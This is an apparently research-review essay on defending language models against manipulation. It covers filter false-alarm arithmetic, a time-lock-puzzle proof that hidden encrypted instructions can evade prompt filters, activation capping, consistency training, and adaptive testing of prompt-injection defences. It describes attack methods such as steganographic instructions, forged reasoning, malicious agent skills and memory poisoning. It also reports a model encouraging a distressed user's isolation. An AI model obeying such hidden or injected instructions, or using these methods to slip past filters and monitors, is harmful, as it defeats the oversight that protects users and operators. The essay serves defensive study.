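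The design accepts a new defence only if its "autoimmunity rate", the share of harmless behaviours it blocks, stays below a limit, typically 1 to 5%. This limit is too loose for an agent that takes many actions. If errors are independent, a defence that wrongly blocks 1% of actions would interfere at least once in 63% of tasks with 100 actions, and one that wrongly blocks 5% would interfere in almost all of them.

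Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is conceptual and they haven't yet run large-scale experiments. COG-IMMUNE's graded restrictions seem to be the most useful idea in the two proposals, because a filter that is wrong most of the time can still be worth having if its response is mild.

### When most flags are false

Even a better filter than the one in the earlier example of rare attacks would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 95 attacks and about 5,000 innocent conversations, so the share of flags that are real is

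$$\frac{100 \times 0.95}{100 \times 0.95 + 999{,}900 \times 0.005} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks to only 2%. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

It also matters how often the filter runs. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of turns has twenty chances to be wrong in a conversation of twenty turns. If its errors are independent, it flags

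$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

of such conversations. To keep the rate for whole conversations at 0.5%, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.025%. Real errors probably aren't independent, because whatever triggered the filter in one turn is often still there in the next. In that case the filter flags fewer conversations but keeps interrupting the same ones.

Checking in two stages makes attacks more common in the traffic that reaches the second stage. If the probe in Anthropic's final system passed on all 100 attacks along with 5.5% of the traffic, one in every 550 conversations reaching the exchange classifier would be an attack, instead of one in 10,000. Most of the classifier's flags would still be false unless it very rarely flagged harmless conversations.

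The right response to a flag therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking a staff member to confirm a refund takes a minute, but suspending every flagged account in the example above would punish about 53 innocent users for each attacker.

### Who gets flagged

Those mistakes affect some users more than others. If all the refusals fell on 1% of the traffic, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that people in that group had 5% of their queries refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with, so science students may have more of their queries refused than the average user does.

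Consistency filters would wrongly flag people whose conversations are supposed to be inconsistent. A novelist's characters lie and contradict each other, and role-players ask the model to be somebody else, which is what persona filters are designed to detect. Consistency filters would also flag people in distress, who have more to lose from a blocked reply than novelists do.

If a filter exempted everything labelled as fiction, attackers could get past it by adding the label. A developer could at least measure the filter's false positive rate separately for fiction, role-play and emotional conversations, in several languages, and choose a milder response where the rate is high. An average over ordinary traffic would hide high rates in these categories, because most of that traffic wouldn't trigger any filter.

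### What cryptography rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work, however well it is trained. The filter in their main theorem may query the model during training but has no access to the model's internals when in use. It must run much faster than the model and accept almost all innocent prompts. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts vary a great deal and that time-lock puzzles exist.

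A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. The version they use requires computing

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers. Anyone who doesn't know them has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in a row. The person who chose them can reduce the exponent first. With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, for example, a solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The maker knows that the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ can be replaced by its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which is 4, and immediately computes $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large $t$.

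The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the result in the wording of an innocent prompt. When a language model writes text, it uses random numbers to choose between plausible next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the encrypted message, so choosing "lovely" over "beautiful" might carry one bit of it. Encrypted bits look random, so the prompt has normal perplexity and a classifier finds nothing harmful in its meaning. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

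Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that change a prompt instead of blocking it, if the hidden message can survive the changes. They also prove a result for output filters that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but there they define harm by a measure that no practical filter can compute. That definition may fit a business plan whose consequences become clear only years later, but not a reply that plainly breaks a museum's refund rule.

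The theorem about prompts concerns a model built to find and obey hidden messages. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That is a good reason for caution with a model from an untrusted source. But their broader conclusion that external filters can't make AI safe goes further than the proof, which shows only that no such filter works for every possible model. It doesn't measure how often a filter fails on an ordinary one.

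A milder version of this gap occurs in practice. Some participants in Anthropic's public test got past the output classifier with ciphers and encodings, which suggests that a model can sometimes work with text that its filter can't interpret. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although Ball and colleagues point out that one might then use the filter instead of the model. It also doesn't rule out a monitor with access to the model's internals. A model has to decode a hidden instruction before it can follow it, and a monitor that reads the model's activations could in principle detect the instruction at that point.

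## Defences inside the model: monitoring, correction and training

A text filter checks only the words, which are indirect evidence of how the model is processing them. Developers with access to the model's internals can work directly on its activations. They can measure or correct these activations while the model writes, or train the model so that manipulative text changes them less.

### Monitoring by projection

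At each layer of the network, the activations for one token are a list of numbers $h$, thousands of entries long. A direction is another list of the same length, $v$, scaled so that its own length is one. To project $h$ onto $v$, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$p = \langle h, v \rangle = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots$$

For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of thousands, $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ would give $p = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. If $v$ is the Assistant Axis, a low $p$ means the model has moved away from its default character. Lu and colleagues averaged $p$ over the tokens of each reply, and they suggest that developers could track it in deployed products as a live measure of drift. This takes very little extra computation because the model already computes $h$.

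Deciding what a low reading should trigger is harder, because a model playing an angel can produce one as easily as a model playing a demon. The projection is therefore better suited to a role much like that of the probe in Anthropic's two-stage classifier, selecting conversations for closer review rather than blocking them. The threshold would also have to differ between languages.

### Putting a floor under the projection

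Activation capping corrects a low reading instead of just reporting it. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activations according to

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest projection it allows. Suppose $\tau = 5$. The activations in the example have a projection of 2, so the minimum is $-3$ and the software adds $3v$. The result is $h = (3.8, 3.4)$, which has a projection of exactly 5. If the projection had been 7, the minimum would have been zero and nothing would have changed. The correction moves $h$ only along $v$, so whatever the activations represent in other directions stays as it was.

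The method sets a lower limit on the projection, although its name suggests an upper one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the same operations to a model's reasoning, uses "cap" only for an upper limit and calls a lower one a "floor". Older steering methods add the same amount of $v$ to every token, whether or not the model has drifted. A floor acts only where the projection is too low, so it should do less damage to ordinary replies.

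To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues computed projections for 912,000 replies in which the models acted as themselves or as somebody else. They tried setting $\tau$ to the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving the models' abilities. The method had a useful effect only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

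According to the paper, the 25th percentile is roughly the Assistant's own average. This is odd, because the Assistant sits near the top of the axis and most of the replies came from models told to take on another role or trait. Perhaps the percentile is counted down from the Assistant end. In any case, a floor at the Assistant's average would correct roughly half of its ordinary replies, though often only slightly. That fits poorly with Anthropic's description of capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched.

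### How much capping helps

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with the 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks described earlier. The paper's text says that harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a summary of the research from DeepLearning.AI, gives rates for each model, from which the relative falls follow:

| Model | Harmful answers without capping | With capping | Relative fall |
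|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% |

About half is the better figure. Anthropic also reports roughly 50% in its own summary, and Llama's starting rate matches the paper's lowest rate for an uncapped model, 65.3%. The 60% may have been a target, since the paper describes the final setting as selected for a reduction of that size.

With capping, a third or more of the jailbreaks still worked. The researchers also appear to have chosen the setting based on its results on these same prompts, so capping might help less against new jailbreaks. Nobody in the study wrote jailbreaks designed to get around the floor.

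*Assistants That Assist Consistently* checks for side effects using 541 instruction-following problems from IFEval, 1,400 general knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8k and 171 problems from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Scores held steady and sometimes rose. Qwen went from 81% to 83% on GSM8k, and Llama from 83.1% to 84.1% on EQ-Bench.

These gains are probably noise. A two-point difference on 1,000 problems is only slightly more than one standard error, and Lu and colleagues found that running the tests with a different software library lowered scores by 2 to 3%. The benchmarks do support the claim that capping leaves maths and factual knowledge largely intact. None of them measures how well the model writes fiction or stays in a role.

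### A distressed user, with and without capping

In one case study, a simulated user tells Qwen they are afraid to talk to anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presents itself as a companion who will always listen without judging. When the user considers living off-grid, Qwen supports the idea, and when they say they will never talk to anyone else again, it promises to stay with them forever. It also misses a possible allusion to suicide. Its position on the axis falls slowly throughout the conversation.

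The researchers then replayed the user's messages with capping. Qwen still offered emotional support, but it also gently suggested connecting with other people. Capping kept the conversation going and improved it, whereas a filter that blocked the drifting replies would have left the user without an answer.

The replay can't show how the conversation would have gone with capped replies, because the user's later messages were responses to the original ones. A user who had received capped replies from the start might have withdrawn less, or stopped writing. Lu and colleagues don't claim that capped replies are the best way to help a person at risk.

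### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

Capping has to run whenever the model writes. Consistency training instead changes the weights so that the model responds to a manipulated prompt as it would to the clean one. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds the manipulation. For the museum's assistant, the clean prompt might ask whether the museum opens on Mondays, and the wrapped prompt might add that the visitor is sure it does. The training target is the model's own response to the clean prompt, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

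Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of this idea. Output matching, which dates from 2024, trains the model to write its clean answer $y$ after reading the wrapped prompt, by minimising

$$L_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Activation matching, which they introduced, ignores the answer and trains the model to process the two prompts alike:

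$$L_{\text{activation}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\,t}\; \bigl\| h_{\theta}^{\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{0}^{\ell,t}(x_{\text{clean}}) \bigr\|^2.$$

Here $h_0$ is the model's activations before training, $\ell$ indexes the layers, and $t$ indexes the tokens that the two prompts share at their end. Matching at every position had made training unstable.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. While the small model Gemma 2 2B read a wrapped question, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean question. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Overwriting the activations in a single layer raised the figure to only 65%, so the suggestion evidently affects the answer by several routes.

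In training runs on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and output matching did better against jailbreaks. Output matching didn't lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and raised it slightly on two models. Using answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as targets gave worse results almost everywhere. This supports taking targets from the model itself, since those can't be out of date or come from a less capable model.

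### Reasoning models under fixed and adaptive attack

Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, output matching takes more computation, because the target includes hundreds or thousands of tokens of private reasoning. Activation matching can still work with a handful of tokens. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used about six, mainly the markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. When a jailbreak rewords the whole request, these are the only tokens at the end of the prompt that match the original. At these tokens, the model has processed the request but has not begun its reasoning.

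The researchers trained five open models on about 100 pairs, each a harmful request and a jailbreak version of it, and on 100 harmless instructions to preserve usefulness. The fixed attack was a set of jailbreaks the models had not seen in training. For the adaptive attack, the researchers trained a language model separately against each defended model, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. This attacker had 40 attempts at each request, and the last three columns give the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked.

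| Model | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, output matching | Fixed, activation matching | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, output matching | Adaptive, activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 0% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
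| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 97% | 15.3% | 0% |

Activation matching did better against the adaptive attacker on four models and equally well on the fifth. But the attacker wasn't always stronger than the fixed jailbreaks. Against Qwen3-1.7B with output matching, it succeeded on 36% of requests with 40 attempts at each, while the fixed jailbreaks succeeded 51% of the time. It must have missed weaknesses that existing jailbreaks exploited, so a 0% success rate for this attacker doesn't rule out that a better attack would work.

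Shah and colleagues also trained the models on separate pairs to resist prompt injection, with much weaker results. On one benchmark, activation matching reduced the success rate of fixed injections against Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 0.7%, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts per case succeeded in 59.3% of cases. With output matching, fixed injections succeeded in 2.5% of cases and the adaptive attacker in 94.4%.

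The extra attempts explain little of this, since eight independent attempts with a 0.7% chance each would succeed at least once in only 5.5% of cases. The adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemma-4-E4B almost every time under either defence. The attacks were also easy to defend against in some respects, because each injection came in a single message and only tried to make the reply begin with a particular word. The test did not include agents that use tools.

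Jailbreak training with activation matching also lowered accuracy on MMLU by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for output matching. The largest loss was on GPT-OSS-20B, where activation matching was no better than output matching against the adaptive attacker.

Shah and colleagues also tested forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues used against agents. They replaced each defended model's private reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. Models with activation matching still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output matching complied. When the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, Qwen3-8B with activation matching refused all 82 requests. Output matching seems to teach refusal together with the reasoning that leads to it, so forged reasoning can remove both. Activation matching apparently leads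 the model to refuse before its reasoning starts.

In Qwen3-8B, the effect of activation matching was close to a single shift in the activations. Adding the shift to the undefended model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply again. At moderate strength, the shift caused almost no refusals of harmless requests, but at the highest strength it made the model refuse about 21% of them. The pattern held only partly in three of the other four models. Where it holds, a developer might get much of the benefit without any training, but anyone with the weights could remove the defence just as easily.

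### Manipulation inside the reply

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, judged output matching more favourably. They compared it with three methods that match internal states, testing all four on several new kinds of manipulation. Only output matching worked on every kind they tried it on.

In one kind of attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Output matching eliminated the effect of these forged openings. The other methods had almost no training signal, probably because the clean and manipulated texts are identical up to the forged words, so their activations already match there.

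In another experiment, a user rejected Gemma-3-27B's work in neutral messages for up to 20 turns, and its replies came to resemble distress. Output matching brought the measured frustration close to zero, but all three internal methods made it worse. Unlike the informal ChatGPT trial of repeated criticism, this experiment included a control without rejections, in which the model never used a command it was given to delete itself.

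A third kind uses harmless-looking biographical facts to make a model adopt the character of someone like Hitler. Gautam and colleagues trained only on facts about Hitler and tested 44 characters. Output matching and one of the internal methods stopped the model from adopting any of them, but the internal method also damaged the model's benign behaviour.

The two studies' results are compatible if the best place to match depends on where the manipulation is. Activations at the start of a reply would be a good target when the manipulation comes before the reply and both versions end the same way, but a poor one when it is in the reply itself or spread over a long exchange. This explanation still needs a direct test because the studies used different models and training data.

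### Changing the role but not the limits

Persona-invariant training allows a role to change how the model talks, but not which requests it refuses. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, compare the model's responses to a harmful request $q$ with and without a persona $p$, and penalise the difference

$$D = \sum_y \pi(y \mid q)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi(y \mid p, q)},$$

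where $\pi(y \mid q)$ is the probability of response $y$. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and it refuses 95% of the time without a persona. If a persona lowers that to 40%, the penalty is about 0.70. If the persona lowers it only to 90%, the penalty is about 0.02. The researchers combined this penalty with training that favours safe answers over harmful ones, and with ordinary instructions to limit unnecessary refusals.

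The hostile personas used in training came from an automated search. For the test below, the researchers used personas from another search, run on a different model.

| Average result | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (share of attempts) | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
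| Consistency in harmless role-play (score) | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 2.63 |

The defence works well here, but most of the gain comes from the rest of the training, which reduced attack success to 9.9% on Qwen and 7.2% on Llama without the penalty. Adding the penalty lowered those rates by a further 4.5 and 2.0 points. The test personas were fixed in advance, so the resulting rates of about 5% don't show what an attacker could achieve by searching against the finished model.

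Refusals of harmless requests rose by about two thirds on Qwen and two fifths on Llama. Several of the test sets consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so refusal rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The role-play scores hardly changed, which is evidence that a model can keep its limits and still play characters.

### What a fixed character costs

Capping is more restrictive, because it holds the model near one character whatever the user asks for. It still allows some role-play. In the case study with the insider-information broker, the capped Qwen accepted the role but suggested lawful alternatives or refused. That works well for a request about insider trading, but it doesn't help a novelist who needs the broker to sound like a criminal.

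*Many Are My Names* gives a further reason to expect some loss. Some of the internal features that moved a model between the Assistant and a role-played character also separated the Assistant from ordinary storytelling. If role-play and storytelling depend partly on the same mechanisms, a floor on the Assistant Axis could make a model's fiction flatter even when the story is harmless. A service could lower the floor for creative writing, but attackers would then frame their requests as creative writing to get the weaker protection.

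The effect of capping on warmth is harder to assess. EQ-Bench scores did not fall, and the capped Qwen still comforted its distressed user. But the projection falls much lower in emotional conversations than in coding ones, so capping probably changes the model's replies more when the conversation is emotional. A test with real users could show whether they find the capped replies caring.

Consistency training poses the greater risk to a model's ability to accept correction, because it trains the model to treat the difference between two prompts as irrelevant. The difference is irrelevant when a visitor merely insists that the museum opens on Mondays, but not when she quotes a notice of new opening hours. Ma and colleagues found that training against pressure can make a model worse at using evidence, which suggests that the risk is real. Developers can reduce it by carefully choosing the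 text they add to prompts and by including examples in which that text should change the answer.

If the clean answer is wrong, consistency training makes the error more stable. Gautam and colleagues cite a finding that this training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment. Capping has a similar limit because it returns a model to its default character, including any faults that character has.

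### One direction, and access to the weights

Lu and colleagues concede that a straight line in activation space is probably too simple to represent the Assistant. Models may represent part of the character nonlinearly, or in weights whose effect doesn't show up in the activations. The choice of direction also matters. Capping activations along the main direction of variation among roles, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, prevented fewer harmful answers than capping along the axis itself.

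Some failures may not involve leaving the Assistant persona. When the museum's assistant accepted the friend's email as a record of its own decision, it remained polite and eager to help, and its projection could well have been normal, in which case capping would have changed nothing. A developer could monitor more directions, such as one for refusal, but each would need its own threshold and add more false alarms.

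Capping also requires software that can change activations while the model runs. A company that uses a model through a provider's API can't do this and has to rely on the provider. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the floor out, so capping protects users of a well-run service better than it stops people from misusing their own copies. Output matching needs only prompts and answers, so a provider's fine-tuning service might be enough.

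Lu and colleagues tested only models that answered without reasoning first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* has since applied caps and floors at a single layer, to every token of a model's reasoning. There too, the threshold was a compromise, because a stronger effect meant changing more of the model's activations.

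## Testing a defence against an adversary who adapts

Lu and colleagues took the jailbreaks for their capping tests from an existing collection. In most tests of defences, the developer likewise runs a published set of attacks against the defended model and reports the share that succeed.

A low share of successful attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. The attacks are public, so the developer may have built the defence with them in mind. They also don't change after they fail, whereas a real attacker sees the refusal and tries something different. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li, 2024) examined defences against which automated, single-message attacks had single-digit success rates. People who could hold a conversation with the defended models succeeded more than 70% of the time.

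### Twelve defences, before and after

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences, adapting their attacks to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of their methods were automated. One used the model's gradients, as the gibberish attacks do, another used reinforcement learning to learn which attacks worked, and the third had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising candidates. The fourth method was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

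| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive programs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
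| A secret check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| A secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents that use tools, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero.

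MELON, a defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. The search program beat it in 76% of cases without being told how MELON works, so secrecy had provided only modest protection.

The competitors beat all 40 of their challenges. On a subset that both the search program and the people attempted, the program succeeded in 69% of cases and the people in 100%. But the 100% figure pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program.

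The programs also had advantages that many real attackers lack. After each attempt against a detector, the search program received the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how long a filter would hold up against a single frustrated customer. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, since the benchmarks differed. None of the twelve defences separates planning from reading as CaMeL does, so the results don't show that such designs fail.

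### How much of the rise is just more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually gets many attempts at each case, which would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, so that each one independently succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 7.7% for 8 attempts and 63% for 100. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts on each case. For 160 independent attempts, the same $p$ would give an 80% chance of at least one success.

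Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% average could mean that every request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. In the second case, making 100 attempts at each request succeeds on only 1% of requests. For an attacker who learns nothing, the formula gives an upper limit, and a success rate well above it is evidence of learning. The success rate of Shah and colleagues' adaptive prompt injections against activation consistency training was far above it.

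An attacker can also start learning late in a test. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and improved rapidly. If the test had stopped early, the defence would have looked strong. Publishing attack success as a curve over the number of attempts is safer than publishing a single figure.

A test with no successes also leaves room for doubt. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

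$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, its true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would get through 63% of the time. To show that such an attacker would succeed at most 5% of the time, a tester would need about 5,840 trials without a success.

Those trials have to be different from one another. If the 300 trials are 30 stories, each reworded ten times, and the rewordings all behave alike, the test effectively has 30 trials, and the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 9.5%. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones tried, so a defence that held may have done so partly because the attacker was weak.

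When many people can reuse a flaw, the success rate per attempt matters less than how long it takes somebody to find the flaw. Testing of Anthropic's final classifier system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries came at random at that rate, another 198,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one more.

### SkillSonar under a revised attack

Some agents can load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. A malicious skill can stay inactive until the user's task provides a pretext for leaking a password or faking an approval. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built SkillSonar, a guard that is itself a skill. It contains instructions for the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's task, then proceed, find a safer way or ask the user.

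The researchers first tested the guard on attacks they had collected before finishing it. They then ran the program that had produced those attacks against the finished guard, with three rounds of revision. After a failed round, a judge model generated an explanation of what had gone wrong.

| Type of risk | Fixed attacks, no guard | Fixed attacks, SkillSonar | Attacker loop, no guard | Attacker loop, SkillSonar |
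|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or hidden claims about the skill | 41.2% | 5.9% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Exceeding permissions | 59.4% | 14.5% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Wasting resources | 61.3% | 11.3% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| Unwanted lasting changes | 36.7% | 18.3% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Running unsafe code | 48.6% | 5.7% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Mishandling private data | 67.7% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 8.3% |

Overall, the guard halved the adaptive attacker's success rate, from 45.1% to 22.9%. But for false claims, in the first row, the revised attacks succeeded almost as often with the guard as without it, which is worrying because the guard had seemed to nearly solve that problem. The percentages are consistent with 32 successes in 60 cases without the guard and 26 with it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. False claims are also the type of risk closest to a destabilising input, because the skill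 gives the agent a false account of what it is and does.

Yang and colleagues gave their attacker only three rounds, and by their description it learned from feedback rather than by reading the guard. A real attacker could read the guard, since it is a text file that anyone can install. An adaptive attack also isn't necessarily stronger than a good fixed one. The fixed attacks in SkillSafetyBench, another team's benchmark, succeeded 93.3% of the time without a guard and 52.9% of the time against SkillSonar, more than twice the success rate of Yang and colleagues' adaptive attacker.

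### APEX and the meaning of zero

*APEX* (2026) presents a more structural defence. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the allowed sources for each action's details. APEX checks every action against this contract before it takes effect. It also plants decoy values that no legitimate step would use, so an action that contains one reveals an attack.

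Fixed attacks never succeeded on five benchmarks and succeeded in one of 180 cases on the sixth. The researchers then adapted three published attack programs, which revised their attacks against each defence separately. None succeeded against APEX. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for zero successes to each test.

| Benchmark subset | Cases | New versions per attack, at most | Success with no defence | Highest true rate not ruled out for APEX |
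|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | 455 | 10 | 53.9% | 0.7% |
| ASB-OPI | 400 | 4 | 86.3% | 0.7% |
| MSB | 212 | 3 | 46.7% | 1.4% |
| SCR-Bench | 150 | 5 | 83.3% | 2.0% |
| SkillInject | 44 | 5 | 47.7% | 6.6% |

The design helps explain this impressive result. On ASB-OPI, the attacker wants the agent to use a tool that the contract doesn't include, so APEX can reject the call however persuasive the injected text is. Rewording the text more times might not help the attacker much.

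An attacker who understood the design would look for ways to do harm through permitted actions, which APEX excludes from its threat model. For example, if the user asks the agent to answer an email using the information in its thread, an attacker may be able to plant something false in the answer. The one fixed attack that succeeded was of this general kind. This is a large exclusion for narrative consistency, because a museum assistant that gives a visitor the wrong opening hours has performed a permitted action with false content.

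The proof that APEX admits only authorised actions also rests on assumptions that an attacker could target. The contract must match what the user wanted, and when several pieces of evidence could support an action, a language model must choose correctly among them. The attack programs received feedback on their attempts, but the procedure as described didn't give them the contract or the decoys' locations.

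### Was the attacker any good?

An attack success rate of zero can reflect a strong defence or a weak attacker. Testing the same attacker against other defences can help show which. In the APEX tests, the adaptive attack succeeded against MELON 29.5% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues reached 76% to 95%. The gap suggests that APEX should face a stronger attacker before anyone relies on its zero, though it isn't a direct measure of the attackers' skill because the models and benchmarks differed.

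PIGuard's results vary just as much. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but an adaptive attack with a small query budget succeeded 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' more intensive search succeeded 71% of the time, again in a different setup. *AutoDojo* also found that some of the ten defences it tested still protected against adaptive attacks, especially those that constrain the whole system.

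An adaptive attacker can change which defence looks better. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory defence that tries to tell a user's real change of mind from a planted one. Fixed poisoning attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against it, compared with 20.0% against a filter that considers only where a statement came from. When the attacker had CAPTURE's weights, the success rate against it rose to 24.7%. That made the simpler filter slightly the more secure of the two, though it also accepted fewer of the user's genuine changes.

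Their paper includes a theorem that explains part of the difficulty. Consider any rule that looks only at a statement's source and at how long ago something last confirmed the belief it contradicts. Against the worst attacker the theorem allows,

$$\text{share of planted claims accepted} + \text{share of genuine changes rejected} \;\ge\; 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how different planted and genuine claims can still look to the rule after the attacker has imitated genuine ones as closely as possible. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the attacker can reduce $\delta$ to 0.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. The rule might accept 35% of planted claims and reject 35% of genuine changes, and a different threshold would only exchange one error for the other. Asking the user can do better because it brings in new information.

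Another reason to doubt a low attack success rate is that developers often test their own defences. They know the weak points best, but they have less reason to keep trying when an attack fails, because the failure makes their defence look good. Yang and colleagues wrote their own attacker, while the APEX team used attack programs written by others but ran them itself. Progent's developers, whose defence enforces rules on an agent's tool use, reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks.

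Independent tests of a defence also need scrutiny. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such test of Progent, which targets the language model that writes Progent's rules. The testers used the small Qwen2.5-7B as that model, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. A higher attack success rate in such a test could come from the weaker model rather than from a better attack.

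### A protocol for narrative consistency

Narrative consistency has no established adaptive test, but these studies suggest what one would need.

The tester should first freeze the defence, including the model version, the thresholds and how it is switched on. How a defence is switched on can matter more than what it contains. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested a security skill called GuardianClaw on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks on the agent's identity succeeded 76.2% of the time when the skill was merely installed and 9.2% when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. If a developer repairs the defence after seeing the attacks, the old results no longer apply and the attacker should be allowed to attack again.

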